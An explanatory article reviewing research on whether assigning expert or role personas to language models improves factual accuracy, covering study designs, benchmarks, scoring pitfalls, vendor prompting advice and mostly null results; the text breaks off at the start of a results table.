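# Do expert and role prompts make language models more factually accurate?

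## What a persona prompt is and how factual accuracy is scored

A persona prompt, or role prompt, is an instruction that assigns a role or identity to a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Examples include "You are a lawyer" and "You are a helpful assistant". People put these instructions before their requests for several reasons, including the hope of getting a more accurate answer.

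Take a question with a settled answer: which gas makes up most of the atmosphere of Mars, nitrogen, oxygen, carbon dioxide or argon? A user can put it to a model in three ways:

- the question and its four options, with nothing before them;
- "You are a helpful assistant", followed by the same question and options;
- "You are an expert in planetary science", followed by the same question and options.

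The right answer is carbon dioxide each time, and neither role contains any information about Mars. Controlled studies test whether the role still changes the share of right answers by repeating the comparison over hundreds or thousands of questions and varying only the role. On average the share changes little, though it rises or falls more with some roles, models and tasks.

The version without the role is the control prompt. Factual accuracy is the share of questions with a known answer that the model answers correctly. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, gave the difference between the two conditions a name:

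Expertise Advantage = accuracy with an expert persona − accuracy with the control prompt

If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right without a role and 72 with one, its Expertise Advantage is 2 percentage points. The same researchers doubt that a large positive value is desirable, since a good model should answer competently without a reminder that it is an expert. But they do ask that the value never fall below zero.

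### Where the role stands in the prompt

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, which makes it an instruction-tuned model. This second stage affects how the model handles a prompt such as "You are a lawyer". A model that has only learned to predict text continues the sentence as if it opened a document, while an instruction-tuned model has been trained to treat it as an instruction.

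The model receives a conversation as one text with labelled parts. The system prompt comes before the conversation, usually from the developer of the product, and sets how the model should behave. The user message holds what the person typed. OpenAI, whose guide for programmers calls the developer's part a "developer message", gives it priority over the user's and compares the pair to a function and its arguments in a programming language. (OpenAI also uses the word "role" for the labels "developer", "user" and "assistant". That sense has nothing to do with personas.)

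A persona can go in the system prompt or the user message. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, studied personas in system prompts because commercial products commonly define them there. One of their four model families, Flan-T5, has no separate slot for a system prompt, so the role and the question have to share one block of text. Someone who types "You are an expert in physics" into a chatbot is putting the persona in the user message, below whatever system prompt the company has written. Results from one placement probably carry over to the other to some degree, but not necessarily exactly.

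### The personas that researchers have tried

Of the 162 roles that Zheng and colleagues tested, 112 were occupations, including a few AI roles such as "AI language model". The other 50 were relationships, covering family, friends, romantic partners, and people from work, school or social life. The researchers also tried giving the role to the model's listener instead of the model ("You are talking to a fireman"), and they reworded both templates with "Imagine" to see whether the phrasing mattered.

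An expert persona explicitly claims expertise. It is in-domain if the expertise matches the question and out-of-domain if it does not, such as "an expert in quantum mechanics" answering questions about popular misconceptions. Luz de Araujo and colleagues wrote some of their experts by hand, one for each task. For others, they had a language model read each question and propose suitable experts at three levels of specialisation. For a question about Bronze Age Crete, these might be experts in history, ancient history and Minoan civilisation.

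The same team tried different levels of education, from "uneducated" to graduate level. They also tried two details that should make no difference, a name (Gustavo, Fatima, Yumi and nine others) and a favourite colour. Researchers who study bias assign demographic identities, such as a gender, a religion or a disability. Those identities imply no particular knowledge, so any change in accuracy they cause is a fault in the model.

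### Three prompts that all pass for "no role"

"Without a persona" can mean at least three things, and they are easy to confuse.

With an empty system prompt, the model receives only the question. A default system prompt is text that the software inserts when the researcher doesn't provide any. For example, the standard template for Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba used in several of these studies, adds a sentence telling the model that it is Qwen and a helpful assistant. A researcher who writes no role for such a model may therefore be unintentionally comparing the expert persona with an assistant persona. In the third control, the researcher deliberately writes "You are a helpful assistant" and treats that as the neutral case.

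The choice of baseline changes what a result means. If an expert role scores the same as "You are a helpful assistant", both could still be better or worse than no role. Zheng and colleagues used the question alone as their control, formatted as each model requires, and tested "AI assistant" as one of the personas. Another experiment could use nearly the same words as its baseline.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance and found that several had no baseline without a persona. At least one made an unequal comparison, in which a stronger model processed the answers produced with the persona. Fifteen of the 21 papers tested only OpenAI's models, often without recording which one. The gains reported in these papers may be real, but it is often impossible to tell how much of them the role caused.

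### Scoring the answers

Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, because a program can mark them by the thousand. Their drawback is that guessing earns points. With four options a blind guesser scores 25 percent on average, and this is the chance level of the test. If a model knows the answers to a share *p* of the questions and guesses blindly among *k* options on the rest, its expected accuracy is

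accuracy = *p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*

A model that knows 60 percent of the answers and guesses at random on the rest would score 70 percent with four options and 64 percent with ten. Guessing also shrinks differences. If a persona raised the known share from 60 to 64 percent, accuracy would rise by 3 points on the four-option test and by 3.6 on the ten-option one. Real models have partial knowledge and do not guess blindly, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it shows why a score of 30 percent on a four-option test is close to no knowledge, since guessing alone would average 25 percent.

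To mark a response, a program must first find the answer, which may appear anywhere in the text. Luz de Araujo and colleagues searched each response with regular expressions, which are text patterns such as "the answer is" followed by a letter. A persona can interfere with this step even when the model's answer is correct. A model playing a chatty neighbour might reply that it would go for the third one, and a program searching for the letter C would mark that answer wrong. Google warns developers that its Gemini 3 models will sometimes ignore instructions in order to stay in their assigned persona. If a model ignores an instruction to reply with one letter, its measured accuracy drops, and the drop looks like a lack of knowledge. Some researchers avoid the problem by comparing the probabilities the model gives to each option's letter instead of marking a written reply.

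This problem can also occur without a persona. In an example from Google's *Prompt design strategies*, a model asked to assign the *Odyssey* to one of four categories correctly picks mythology but adds an unrequested explanation. Google's remedy is to rewrite the request as an explicit multiple-choice question. An experiment on personas needs format instructions that are just as explicit and are identical in both conditions.

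Arithmetic problems usually have no answer options, so guessing earns almost nothing. The program compares the final number with the correct one. Free answers, such as an explanation or a piece of advice, are harder to score. Researchers often use an LLM judge, a second language model that reads the question and the answer and gives a mark or picks the better of two answers. This is cheap and works for questions with no single right answer. But the mark may reflect clarity, length or confidence as well as truth, so a higher mark from a judge is weaker evidence of accuracy than a higher score against an answer key.

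Six benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing models, recur in the literature on personas.

| Benchmark | What it contains | Form of the answer | Score from blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam-style questions in 57 subjects, from law and medicine to physics | One of four options | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder successor in 14 subject areas, with more weight on reasoning | One of up to ten options | About 10% |
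| TruthfulQA | 817 questions that invite a popular misconception as the answer | Options, or free text | Depends on the number of options |
| GSM8K | School-level word problems in arithmetic; the test set has 1,319 | A number | Near zero |
| AQuA | Word problems in algebra | One of five options | 20% |
| MT-Bench | 80 open-ended, two-turn tasks, including writing, coding and reasoning | Free text, which an LLM judge marks from 1 to 10 | None |

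These tests measure different things. MMLU relies heavily on recall, so it comes closest to what people mean by a factual question. Zheng and colleagues drew all 2,410 of their questions from it, balanced across 26 subjects. GSM8K and AQuA hardly test knowledge of the world. A role that improves scores on them has helped the model calculate or write out its steps, which does not show that the role would improve answers to factual questions. MT-Bench scores measure overall quality, which includes correctness.

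### Accuracy apart from tone, format and authority

A persona can change an answer considerably without changing its accuracy. One reply to the question about Mars might be "Carbon dioxide." Another might begin "As a planetary scientist", describe the thin air and the polar caps, and then give carbon dioxide as the answer. The second reply differs in tone and format, and some readers would trust it more, but both replies get the same score on an accuracy test. If the second had given nitrogen as the answer, it would have scored zero, though it might still have sounded more convincing than the first.

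How authoritative an answer sounds is therefore separate from how accurate it is, and confusing the two is risky. Luz de Araujo and colleagues warn that the label "expert" in persona prompting may lead users to overestimate a model's reliability. The concern is practical, since expert roles do change the style and amount of detail in longer answers.

### How the practice spread, and what developers now advise

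Users began trying expert roles soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Luz de Araujo and colleagues point to a popular Reddit prompting guide from June 2023 that included the formula "Act as a {role}". Model developers soon gave similar advice. In *Give Claude a role*, which was online in May 2024, Anthropic told customers to describe the role in detail because more information would help the model embody it.

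In documentation still online in November 2025, Anthropic called role prompting the most powerful way to use a system prompt and listed "Enhanced accuracy" as its first benefit, separately from tone. The page's evidence was two worked examples. In one, Claude reviews a software contract, first without a role and then as the chief lawyer of a large technology company, and the second review finds much more wrong with the contract. But the second prompt also explains that the contract concerns the company's core data infrastructure and asks for a professional opinion, so the example cannot isolate the role's effect.

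Anthropic already sounded more doubtful that month in *Best practices for prompt engineering for 2026* (2025), which lists role prompting among techniques that modern models need less. It says that "You are a helpful assistant" often works better than telling the model it is a world-renowned expert who never makes mistakes, and that it is often more effective to state which perspective the answer should take. Anthropic's current guide, *Prompting best practices*, keeps a short section on roles, where the stated benefit is that a role "focuses Claude's behavior and tone". Anthropic does promise better accuracy in this guide, but from including a few worked examples in the prompt.

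OpenAI's advice has also varied. Its general guide suggests opening a developer message with an "Identity" section on the assistant's purpose, style and goals, and still contains a sample prompt that begins "You are a world class web developer". The template in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* starts with a role of one or two sentences. The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* presented this as a comeback for role definitions, which part of the prompting community had dismissed. However, the template describes the role as the model's "function, context, and job", which is closer to a job description than to a claim of expertise and may well give the model information it lacked. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the guide to its newest models, gives advice on personality and writing style but none on expert roles.

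Google tells developers to put role definitions in the system instruction or at the very start of the user's prompt. Google's separate prompting guide lists persona and tone as different components and describes the persona partly by its strengths. None of the three companies supports its current advice on roles with a measurement of factual accuracy, and most of that advice is about how the assistant should behave and sound.

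## Why an expert role might be expected to produce truer answers

Even without measurements from the developers, there is a real argument that an expert role should make answers more accurate. It starts from how language models learn, and it has five premises:

1. A model trained to predict text learns to imitate the different kinds of author who wrote it.
2. What experts write is true more often than what other people write.
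3. If the prompt names an expert, the model continues as that kind of author.
4. Without the role, the model would answer as a less reliable author.
5. The model holds the right answer but fails to give it by default.

If all five premises hold for a given model and question, adding the role should replace a wrong answer with a right one. The first two have reasonable support, but the other three are more doubtful, especially for current models.

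A toy calculation shows how the premises fit together. Suppose there are only two kinds of author, careful and careless. A careful author answers a question correctly with probability *c*, and a careless one with probability *u*. The model treats the author of the reply as careful with probability *q*, so

accuracy = *q* × *c* + (1 − *q*) × *u*

and if the role raises *q* to *q′*,

gain = (*q′* − *q*) × (*c* − *u*)

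Suppose careful authors are right 90 percent of the time and careless ones 40 percent. A model that gives the two groups equal weight scores 65 percent. A role that raises the weight on careful authors to 90 percent brings the score to 85 percent, a gain of 20 points. But if the model already gives careful authors a weight of 95 percent, it scores 87.5 percent without a role, and no role can add more than 2.5 points. If careful authors do no better on the question than careless ones, the role adds nothing. These numbers are only illustrative, because real models do not divide authors neatly into two groups.

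### Learning to imitate authors

*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) supports the first premise with an imaginary encyclopedia whose contributors hold different beliefs. Each article has a single author, who writes in line with their own beliefs. To predict the rest of an article, a model therefore has to infer from the opening what sort of author is writing and continue with what that author would believe.

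The premise holds only if models track something about the author of the text they predict. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, tested this in chess, where players have numerical skill ratings. He trained small language models on the written moves of 16 million online games, without explaining the rules. He then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5 percent of the time on the larger model, compared with 69.3 percent on the same network with random weights. The model's estimate of skill also affected its play. When Karvonen subtracted the direction that represented high skill from the activations, the model's win rate against a weak setting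 of the chess program Stockfish fell from 69.6 to 11.9 percent.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues against a stronger version of the premise, in which the model simulates one author at a time and nothing else. The paper considers this implausible for capable models, because predicting what someone writes also requires a model of the world they are writing about. If a model's knowledge of planets is part of a general picture of the world, it can use that knowledge whichever author it imitates. An expert role would then affect how much of that knowledge the model uses in its answer, but would not add to it.

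### Whether models group reliable sources together

Experts are right more often than other people about their own subjects. It is less obvious that a model could learn this, since most of the training text isn't labeled as true or false.

In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model can group together sources that tend to be truthful by using other features they share, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. The model can then infer from the context whether the current text belongs to the group, and continue truthfully or untruthfully to match. They call such a group a persona, meaning a cluster of sources in the training data rather than a role assigned in a prompt. They also hypothesized that a model can do this only if the truthful sources have features in common.

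Their first experiment used Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model from Stanford, and the misconception questions of TruthfulQA. They trained probes to predict whether the model's answer would be truthful, using only its activations for the question. The best probe was modestly better than chance, with an F1 score of about 65 percent (F1 combines misses and false alarms). The researchers think the probe was probably detecting the question's style or a false assumption in it, so the result is compatible with the hypothesis but provides little evidence about authors.

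In the second experiment, the team trained Alpaca further on truthful answers to 80 percent of the TruthfulQA questions, then tested it on the remaining 164, which concerned unrelated facts. They also trained versions on untruthful answers and, as controls, on ordinary questions from TriviaQA and MS MARCO. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers on the 164 TruthfulQA questions and on 83 misconceptions from another benchmark, BIG-bench.

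| Further training | TruthfulQA, LLM judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | BIG-bench misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| Truthful answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

Learning that blood type does not determine personality cannot teach a model that one cold day is weak evidence about the climate, so training must have changed something more general. Practice at answering questions does not explain the gain, since neither control raised the score. Training on a fifth of the questions worked about as well as training on four fifths. But a model can exploit patterns in TruthfulQA. Joshi and colleagues note that many of its questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer. On the BIG-bench questions, truthful training raised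 the score by only 5 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points on each score, while the loss from untruthful training was much clearer.

To test the second half of the hypothesis, the team trained small models from scratch on arithmetic written by invented authors. Every operator had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction, and each author mostly used one or the other. When the truthful authors formed a consistent group, the model extended an author's truthfulness to an operator that author had never used in the training data. When different authors were right about different operators, the model did not generalize in this way. Probes could read both the true and the false answer from the model's activations, whichever author it was imitating. This suggests that the model computed both answers and then output the one that fit the author.

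These results support premise 1 and make it plausible that a model can use premise 2. They provide no direct evidence for premise 3, because Joshi and colleagues trained the models and never assigned them a role. In the arithmetic experiment, a symbol at the start of each line identified its author, which is a much clearer signal than a job title in a prompt.

### GPT-3 as Professor Smith

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) used something closer to a role prompt in the paper that introduced the TruthfulQA benchmark. They tested six prompts on the largest version of GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model trained to predict text but not to follow instructions.

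The default prompt consisted of six sample questions with good answers. The "helpful" prompt used the same six but attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who had been told to take each question literally, avoid common myths, and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The "harmful" prompt had three sample answers in the voice of a conspiracy theorist. Two other prompts set the question in an online chat or a blog post, and another gave the model only the question. Human judges marked whether each answer was true and whether it was informative.

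| Prompt for GPT-3 | True answers (%) | True and informative answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 28.9 | 23.4 |
| Default | 20.4 | 18.2 |
| Blog post | 35.7 | 24.0 |
| Chat | 47.5 | 23.3 |
| Helpful (Professor Smith) | 58.1 | 21.4 |
| Harmful (conspiracy theorist) | 12.5 | 10.9 |

The helpful prompt, which features the professor, produced almost three times the default prompt's share of true answers (first column). Of the 37.7 points it gained, 34.5 came from answers that were true but uninformative. The benchmark counts "I have no comment" as true because it asserts nothing false, and the professor's instructions recommended that reply. The share of questions that GPT-3 actually answered correctly rose by only 3.2 points. That share was still 2 points lower than with no prompt at all, and slightly lower than with the blog post, whose author had no credentials.

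Even the 3.2-point gain is hard to attribute to the role. The prompt combined a professor role with three instructions, any of which could have had an effect by itself. The default prompt also started at a disadvantage, because the researchers had used it to filter out questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, and 437 of the 817 questions were those left after filtering. The added caution was valuable, since the share of false answers fell from about 80 to 42 percent, but factual accuracy as defined earlier hardly changed.

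The conspiracy theorist prompt is better evidence for premise 3. Given those three sample answers, GPT-3 gave true and informative answers to 10.9 percent of the questions, compared with 18.2 percent with the default prompt. The model apparently did imitate an unreliable author, although the prompt showed how such an author answers rather than only naming one. In this experiment, imitation more clearly worsened answers than improved them.

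### Whether naming an expert selects one

Premise 3 supports the argument only if the words "You are an expert in physics" shift the model towards what physicists write. The premise would fail if the words had no effect or changed only the style of the answer.

One reason to doubt that an expert role helps is that experts rarely state their expertise in their writing. A physics paper, for example, usually starts with the physics. Sentences claiming expertise are probably more common in advertisements, fiction and online arguments, so a model that has learned who writes them may not associate them with accuracy. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) provides some indirect evidence. In its experiments, adding phrases such as "I'm 100% sure" to trivia questions led to lower accuracy than adding expressions of uncertainty. Claiming certainty is different from claiming expertise, so the result only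 shows that an authoritative opening doesn't necessarily improve answers.

A web address might be a more informative label than an expert role. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), researchers supplied each training document's address along with its text. They tentatively suggest that this may lead the model to favour documents from useful sources. Complete domain names such as en.wikipedia.org worked better than suffixes such as "org", by half a point on their average score. A complete domain name accompanies thousands of real documents from the same source. Physics textbooks don't begin with "You are an expert", so that phrase may be closer to "org" in how little it narrows down the source.

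A role prompt might well reproduce an expert's style more reliably than their accuracy. An expert's vocabulary and tone run through everything they write, so copying them helps a model predict almost every sentence, whereas knowing a rare fact helps it predict only a few words in a few documents.

### Who answers when there is no role

Premise 4 was plausible for GPT-3. It was trained to continue text from the web, where popular myths are common, and Lin and colleagues found that its larger versions repeated more of them. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. With the default prompt, the smallest version gave true answers to 37.0 percent of the questions, and the largest to 20.4 percent.

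Developers have already trained instruction-tuned models to act as a helpful assistant that tries to answer correctly. If that training has worked, the default answer may already be the model's best attempt, leaving little for an expert role to improve. In an update to their paper, Lin and colleagues reported that newer models, including an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, did better on TruthfulQA and that the largest of them no longer did worse than smaller ones. Measuring how much the type of training changes the effect of a role requires experiments that compare models directly.

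*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compared this default character with others a model can play. Three open models, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3, answered the same 240 questions in 275 roles, and the researchers used the average activations for each role to find the main dimension along which the roles differed. In all three models, it ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as a bard or a ghost, to professional roles such as evaluator, reviewer, analyst and consultant. The default assistant was almost at the professional end.

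When Lu and colleagues told these models to be a lawyer or an economist, the models usually took on the work but still identified as an assistant. Qwen 3, playing an economist, named the laboratory that developed it when asked where it came from. The economist role therefore seems to be only a small change from the assistant. But Lu and colleagues compared activations and self-descriptions and did not check whether the roles differed in accuracy, so a change that is small by those measures could still conceivably matter for some questions.

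In Karvonen's chess experiments, adding the high-skill direction throughout games from the normal starting position raised the larger model's win rate only from 69.6 to 72.3 percent. When games began with 20 random moves, it raised the win rate from 16.7 to 43.2 percent. Karvonen suggests that the random moves made the players look weak, so the model predicted more weak play. If language models behave similarly, an expert role should help most when something in the prompt suggests a poor author, and much less when someone asks a modern chatbot a plain question. This is an analogy from a small chess model, though, and Karvonen changed the model's activations directly, which is more forceful than adding a sentence to a prompt.

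Premise 4 would be false for a model that answered as accurately without a role as it did in its best expert role. Most of the average effects researchers have measured are small enough to make this plausible.

### Three senses of "knowing" an answer

A plain expert role contains no facts about its subject, so it can only work by elicitation. This means getting a model to state or use information it already holds, as opposed to giving it new information. Whether there is anything to elicit depends on what it means for a model to know something, and researchers use the word in at least three senses:

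- The model can produce the answer under some prompt.
- The model produces the answer reliably, whichever way someone asks.
- Someone with access to the model's internal states can read the answer from them, whether or not the model ever produces it.

Premise 5 requires that some prompt can produce the answer but that the model doesn't give it reliably. A role can't help if the model already gives the answer reliably or if no prompt produces it.

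Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured the gap between the first two senses. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, sampling eight responses to each prompt. A model "encodes" a fact if, given the passage that leads up to it in the original article, the model usually completes the fact correctly or correctly answers a question placed after the passage. It "knows" the fact if it is usually right on each of four questions, which cover two phrasings and two directions. One of their facts is that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model might be able to say where Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

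GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts but failed on between a quarter and a third of them when they had to answer directly. The standard is strict, since one failure in four is enough for a fact to count as failed. Even so, recent models clearly hold information that a direct question does not always bring out, and to this extent premise 5 is true.

A role would not necessarily bring out facts that a model has encoded. Calderon and colleagues did not test roles, but they compared wordings close to the source text with more natural ones, and none of 104 statistical tests found a significant difference. The passages that brought out encoded facts were about 100 words long and closely related to the fact, so they gave far more of a reminder than a job title would. Letting the model reason before it answered also helped. In models built for this, reasoning recovered 40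 to 65 percent of the facts that they encoded but did not recall directly.

In Calderon and colleagues' tests, all but one of the 13 models recalled fewer facts when they had to answer in the reverse direction, but with multiple-choice options they did no worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. Most experiments on personas use multiple-choice questions, where the options already help the model recall the answer. The results therefore suggest that a role would have more room to help when the model has to supply the answer itself.

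The third sense is broader. *Inside-Out* (2025) says a model has hidden knowledge when some method of scoring answers from its internal states ranks them more accurately than any method based on its outputs. In the three models it covers, internal scoring found an average of 40 percent more knowledge. A user cannot count on reaching this extra knowledge by changing the prompt.

A chess model's internal knowledge and its behaviour can diverge widely. Maia-2, which is not a language model, predicts the moves of human players at a chosen rating. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examines positions where it blunders when set to a low rating but finds the best move when set to a high one. Probes of its internal states detected 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece, with about 96 percent accuracy, and the rating made almost no difference. But at the lowest ratings,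 Maia-2 chose the best move only 14.4 percent of the time. This rose to 82.8 percent when the researchers retrained only its final layer, which turns internal states into moves.

So an instruction about skill can keep a model from using what it has represented. The experiment does not support the conclusion that the opposite instruction would release knowledge in an ordinary chatbot. Maia-2 has no neutral setting, so someone must always choose a rating, and the low ratings are meant to make it play badly. Telling a language model to play someone ignorant is the nearest equivalent to a low rating. An expert role helps only if the model would otherwise leave some of its knowledge unused.

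### One question where a role could help and one where it could not

Suppose someone asks the largest GPT-3 of 2021 about the smashed mirror. Its training text includes many people who repeat the superstition and many who describe broken glass, and the model has learned to imitate both (premise 1). Physicists mostly belong to the second group (premise 2). Without a role, the model gives the superstition (premise 4), though it very probably encodes the fact that mirrors shatter, since even a smaller version of GPT-3 gave that answer (premise 5). If the user adds "A physicist answers the following question", the model may well answer with broken glass instead. Whether it does depends on premise 3, which the user could check by running the question many times with and without the physicist. The same role would probably make no difference with a current chatbot, which would already treat the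 bad luck as a superstition.

Now suppose that someone asks a small model which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, and the model never learned the fact. This is common for small models. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, the smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 failed to encode 85 percent of the facts. Adding "You are a historian of rock music" doesn't give the model an answer to retrieve, even if it imitates historians perfectly well and historians are much more reliable than whoever it imitates by default. In the toy calculation, *c* and *u* are both at the level of a guess, so the difference between them is zero. With the role, the model might name a different band, perhaps in the assured tone of a historian.

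A more specific role could change the result by giving the model information about the answer. "You are an expert on Manchester bands" narrows the possible answers, and "You are the biographer of Oasis" nearly states the answer. An experimenter who wants to know whether expertise itself helps has to keep such hints out of the role or put the same hints in the control prompt.

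## The average effect of adding a role to factual questions

Zheng and colleagues tested 162 roles on a large set of ordinary factual questions and found none that did significantly better than the question alone. If the argument for expert roles is right, at least some of them should have raised accuracy. Most tests on newer models, including one from September 2026, gave similar results, though clear gains were reported in one clinical experiment.

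### How Zheng and colleagues set up the comparison

The researchers drew 100 random questions from each MMLU subject, dropped very long ones, and kept the more popular subjects from eight domains: law, medicine, computer science, mathematics, politics, psychology, natural science and economics. They collected more than 300 roles and removed the uncommon ones. The remaining roles include mother-in-law, blacksmith, statistician and "Medical Diagnostic AI". Every role is just a title. "You are a physicist" implies expertise, but they did not test stronger claims, such as "You are a world-leading expert in physics".

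Each role appeared in four templates, which assigned it to either the model or its listener, with or without the word "Imagine". For models with a separate system prompt, the template went in the system prompt, and the user message asked only for the number of the correct option. The control prompt used the same user message with no system prompt. Running every combination of role, template and question produces about 1.56 million answers per model.

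The control prompt may not have been free of roles for every model. Qwen2.5's template adds a sentence by default that tells the model it is an assistant, and Zheng and colleagues do not say whether they removed it. If they didn't, their Qwen results compare 162 roles with an assistant role.

To estimate the effect of each role, the team used a mixed-effects regression, which in simplified form is

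accuracy = baseline + effect of the role + adjustment for the model + error

The control prompt is the reference, so its effect is zero by definition. The coefficient for "lawyer" is the estimated difference between the lawyer role and no role. The adjustment accounts for stronger models scoring higher in every condition. This regression estimates one average effect for each role across all the models, so the researchers also ran a separate regression for each of six models.

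### No role did significantly better than the control

When all the models were analyzed together, even the best-performing roles did not differ significantly from the control. In the separate regressions for each model, most roles also had no significant effect, and some lowered accuracy, such as "ecologist" with Mistral. None of the 162 roles had a significant effect on the 7- or 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. More roles had a negative effect on the larger Llama 3 model than on the others. The researchers took this as a possible sign that size matters, but they also found that sensitivity to roles did not grow with model size.

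The paper's title refers to the "helpful assistant" role, one of 20 AI roles on the list. Like the other 161 roles, it did not significantly improve accuracy compared with asking the question alone.

These results don't rule out small effects from some roles. On a single model, a score from 2,410 questions has a margin of error of just under 2 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a one-point gain, but it would almost certainly have detected the 20-point gain in the toy calculation.

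Zheng and colleagues also found that in-domain roles did better than out-of-domain ones, with a coefficient of 0.004, or about 4 more right answers per 1,000 questions. The difference is statistically significant because there were so many answers, but no user would notice it. It is also not an Expertise Advantage, because it compares, for example, a lawyer role with a doctor role on legal questions, rather than a lawyer role with no role. Since no role beat the control, the lawyer role might do better only because the doctor role lowers accuracy slightly more.

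The other differences were similarly small. Work and school roles did somewhat better than other types. Among family and romantic roles, gender-neutral ones such as "parent" did better than gendered ones, and feminine roles did slightly better than masculine ones. For occupations, the percentage of men in the job did not predict accuracy (p = 0.56).

Telling the model whom it was talking to worked slightly better than telling it who it was. This counts a little against the theory that a role works by selecting an author, since only the second kind of prompt names the author. But most of the 162 roles aren't experts in any subject MMLU tests, so the result is weak evidence about expert roles.

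The wording of the role explained little of the difference in accuracy. Overall, models answered slightly more accurately when the role had a more common name or the prompt more closely resembled the question. The correlation between resemblance and accuracy ranged from 0.39 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to −0.02 in the 72-billion-parameter version, so a rule that works for one model may not work for a larger version of it.

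### Trying to pick the best role for each question

Even if no role helps on average, different roles might help on different questions. If they did so predictably, a program should be able to learn which role suits which question. Zheng and colleagues tested this on the largest model they had from each family, using 70 percent of the questions for training, 10 percent for validation and 20 percent for testing.

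The researchers tried several methods of choosing a role. The simplest used either the role that did best on the training questions or the role whose prompt most resembled the question. Another trained a classifier to identify the question's domain, then used the best role from that domain. The last trained a classifier to predict directly which of the 162 roles would lead to the right answer.

Most of these methods did only marginally better than picking a role at random, and with Qwen2.5 they did worse. A role from the right domain didn't help much, as one would expect from a coefficient of 0.004. Errors in identifying the domain were not the main problem, since the domain classifier was right 78.1 percent of the time.

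The researchers also used the answer key to pick the best role for each question, and accuracy rose markedly. Real users cannot do this oracle selection because they don't have the answers, and some of the increase comes from having 162 chances to get each question right. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the effect of a role may be largely random. The paper's abstract mentions the increase next to the failure of the automatic methods, so a hasty reader could wrongly infer that the right role works if one can find it.

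### What an average near zero can hide

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly without a role. With the role, it corrects five of its mistakes but gets five other questions wrong that it had answered correctly. Its accuracy is still 70 percent, so the average effect is zero, even though 10 answers changed between right and wrong. Averaging over roles or models can hide differences in the same way, for example when one role helps and another does equal harm.

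Roles seem to change answers more than rewording does. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave seven models 162 personas (a different list that happens to have the same length) and compared them with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". The personas produced more variation than the paraphrases with every model and on all five datasets. Some of the datasets cover beliefs and values, where one would expect a persona to matter, but others cover subjects such as history and mathematics.

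Variation between roles is useful to someone who wants a correct answer only if they can predict whether a given role will help or hurt accuracy. The persona search was an attempt to predict this, and it mostly failed.

### How the conclusion reversed between versions

Zheng and colleagues posted the first version of the paper in November 2023 under the title *Is "A Helpful Assistant" the Best Role for Large Language Models?* It covered three models and 2,457 questions, and reported that interpersonal roles, such as friend or parent, consistently improved performance. In October 2024 they replaced it with a retitled version, which concluded that personas do not improve performance. Findings of EMNLP 2024, a peer-reviewed volume from a large conference on language processing, published that version.

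Both versions used 162 roles, but the questions and the models changed. The final version tested four model families, and the models from three of them were released after the first version came out: Mistral's in December 2023, Llama 3 in April 2024 and Qwen2.5 in September 2024, weeks before the revision. Flan-T5 models are therefore the only ones that both versions could have tested.

The most likely explanation is that the early benefit was specific to the early models. The final paper doesn't discuss the reversal, and the question set changed at the same time as the models, so the contribution of each change can't be determined exactly. The ethics section says that masculine roles did better than feminine ones, but the results section says they did slightly worse, so the ethics passage looks like a leftover from an earlier draft.

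Some later papers still cite the first version as evidence that roles help. A citation's date doesn't identify the version, because both versions share one online record that begins in 2023. For example, Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, dates the study to 2023 but correctly gives its final conclusion.

### One sentence of expertise on a 2026 model

The models in the final version are old too. Flan-T5 dates from 2022, and the newest, Qwen2.5, is two years old. The largest model had 72 billion parameters, and the researchers left out commercial models because of the cost. They also told the models to reply with only a number, so the models couldn't write out their reasoning. Current models often reason at length before they answer, which might make the effect of a role smaller or different.

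Kassis ran his test in September 2026 on Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model released that month. The questions came from nine scientific tests, and each had an answer that a program could check. Every question went to the model with five different system prompts:

- "You are a helpful assistant."
- One sentence with a matching role, such as "You are an experienced bioinformatician."
- A full profile of the matching profession, typically about 2,500 words on its methods, tools and common errors.
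- A profile of similar length from an unrelated field.
- A general guide to scientific rigor that mentions no field.

The table gives the percentage of right answers for the first four.

| Test | Questions | Assistant | Role sentence | Matching profile | Unrelated profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
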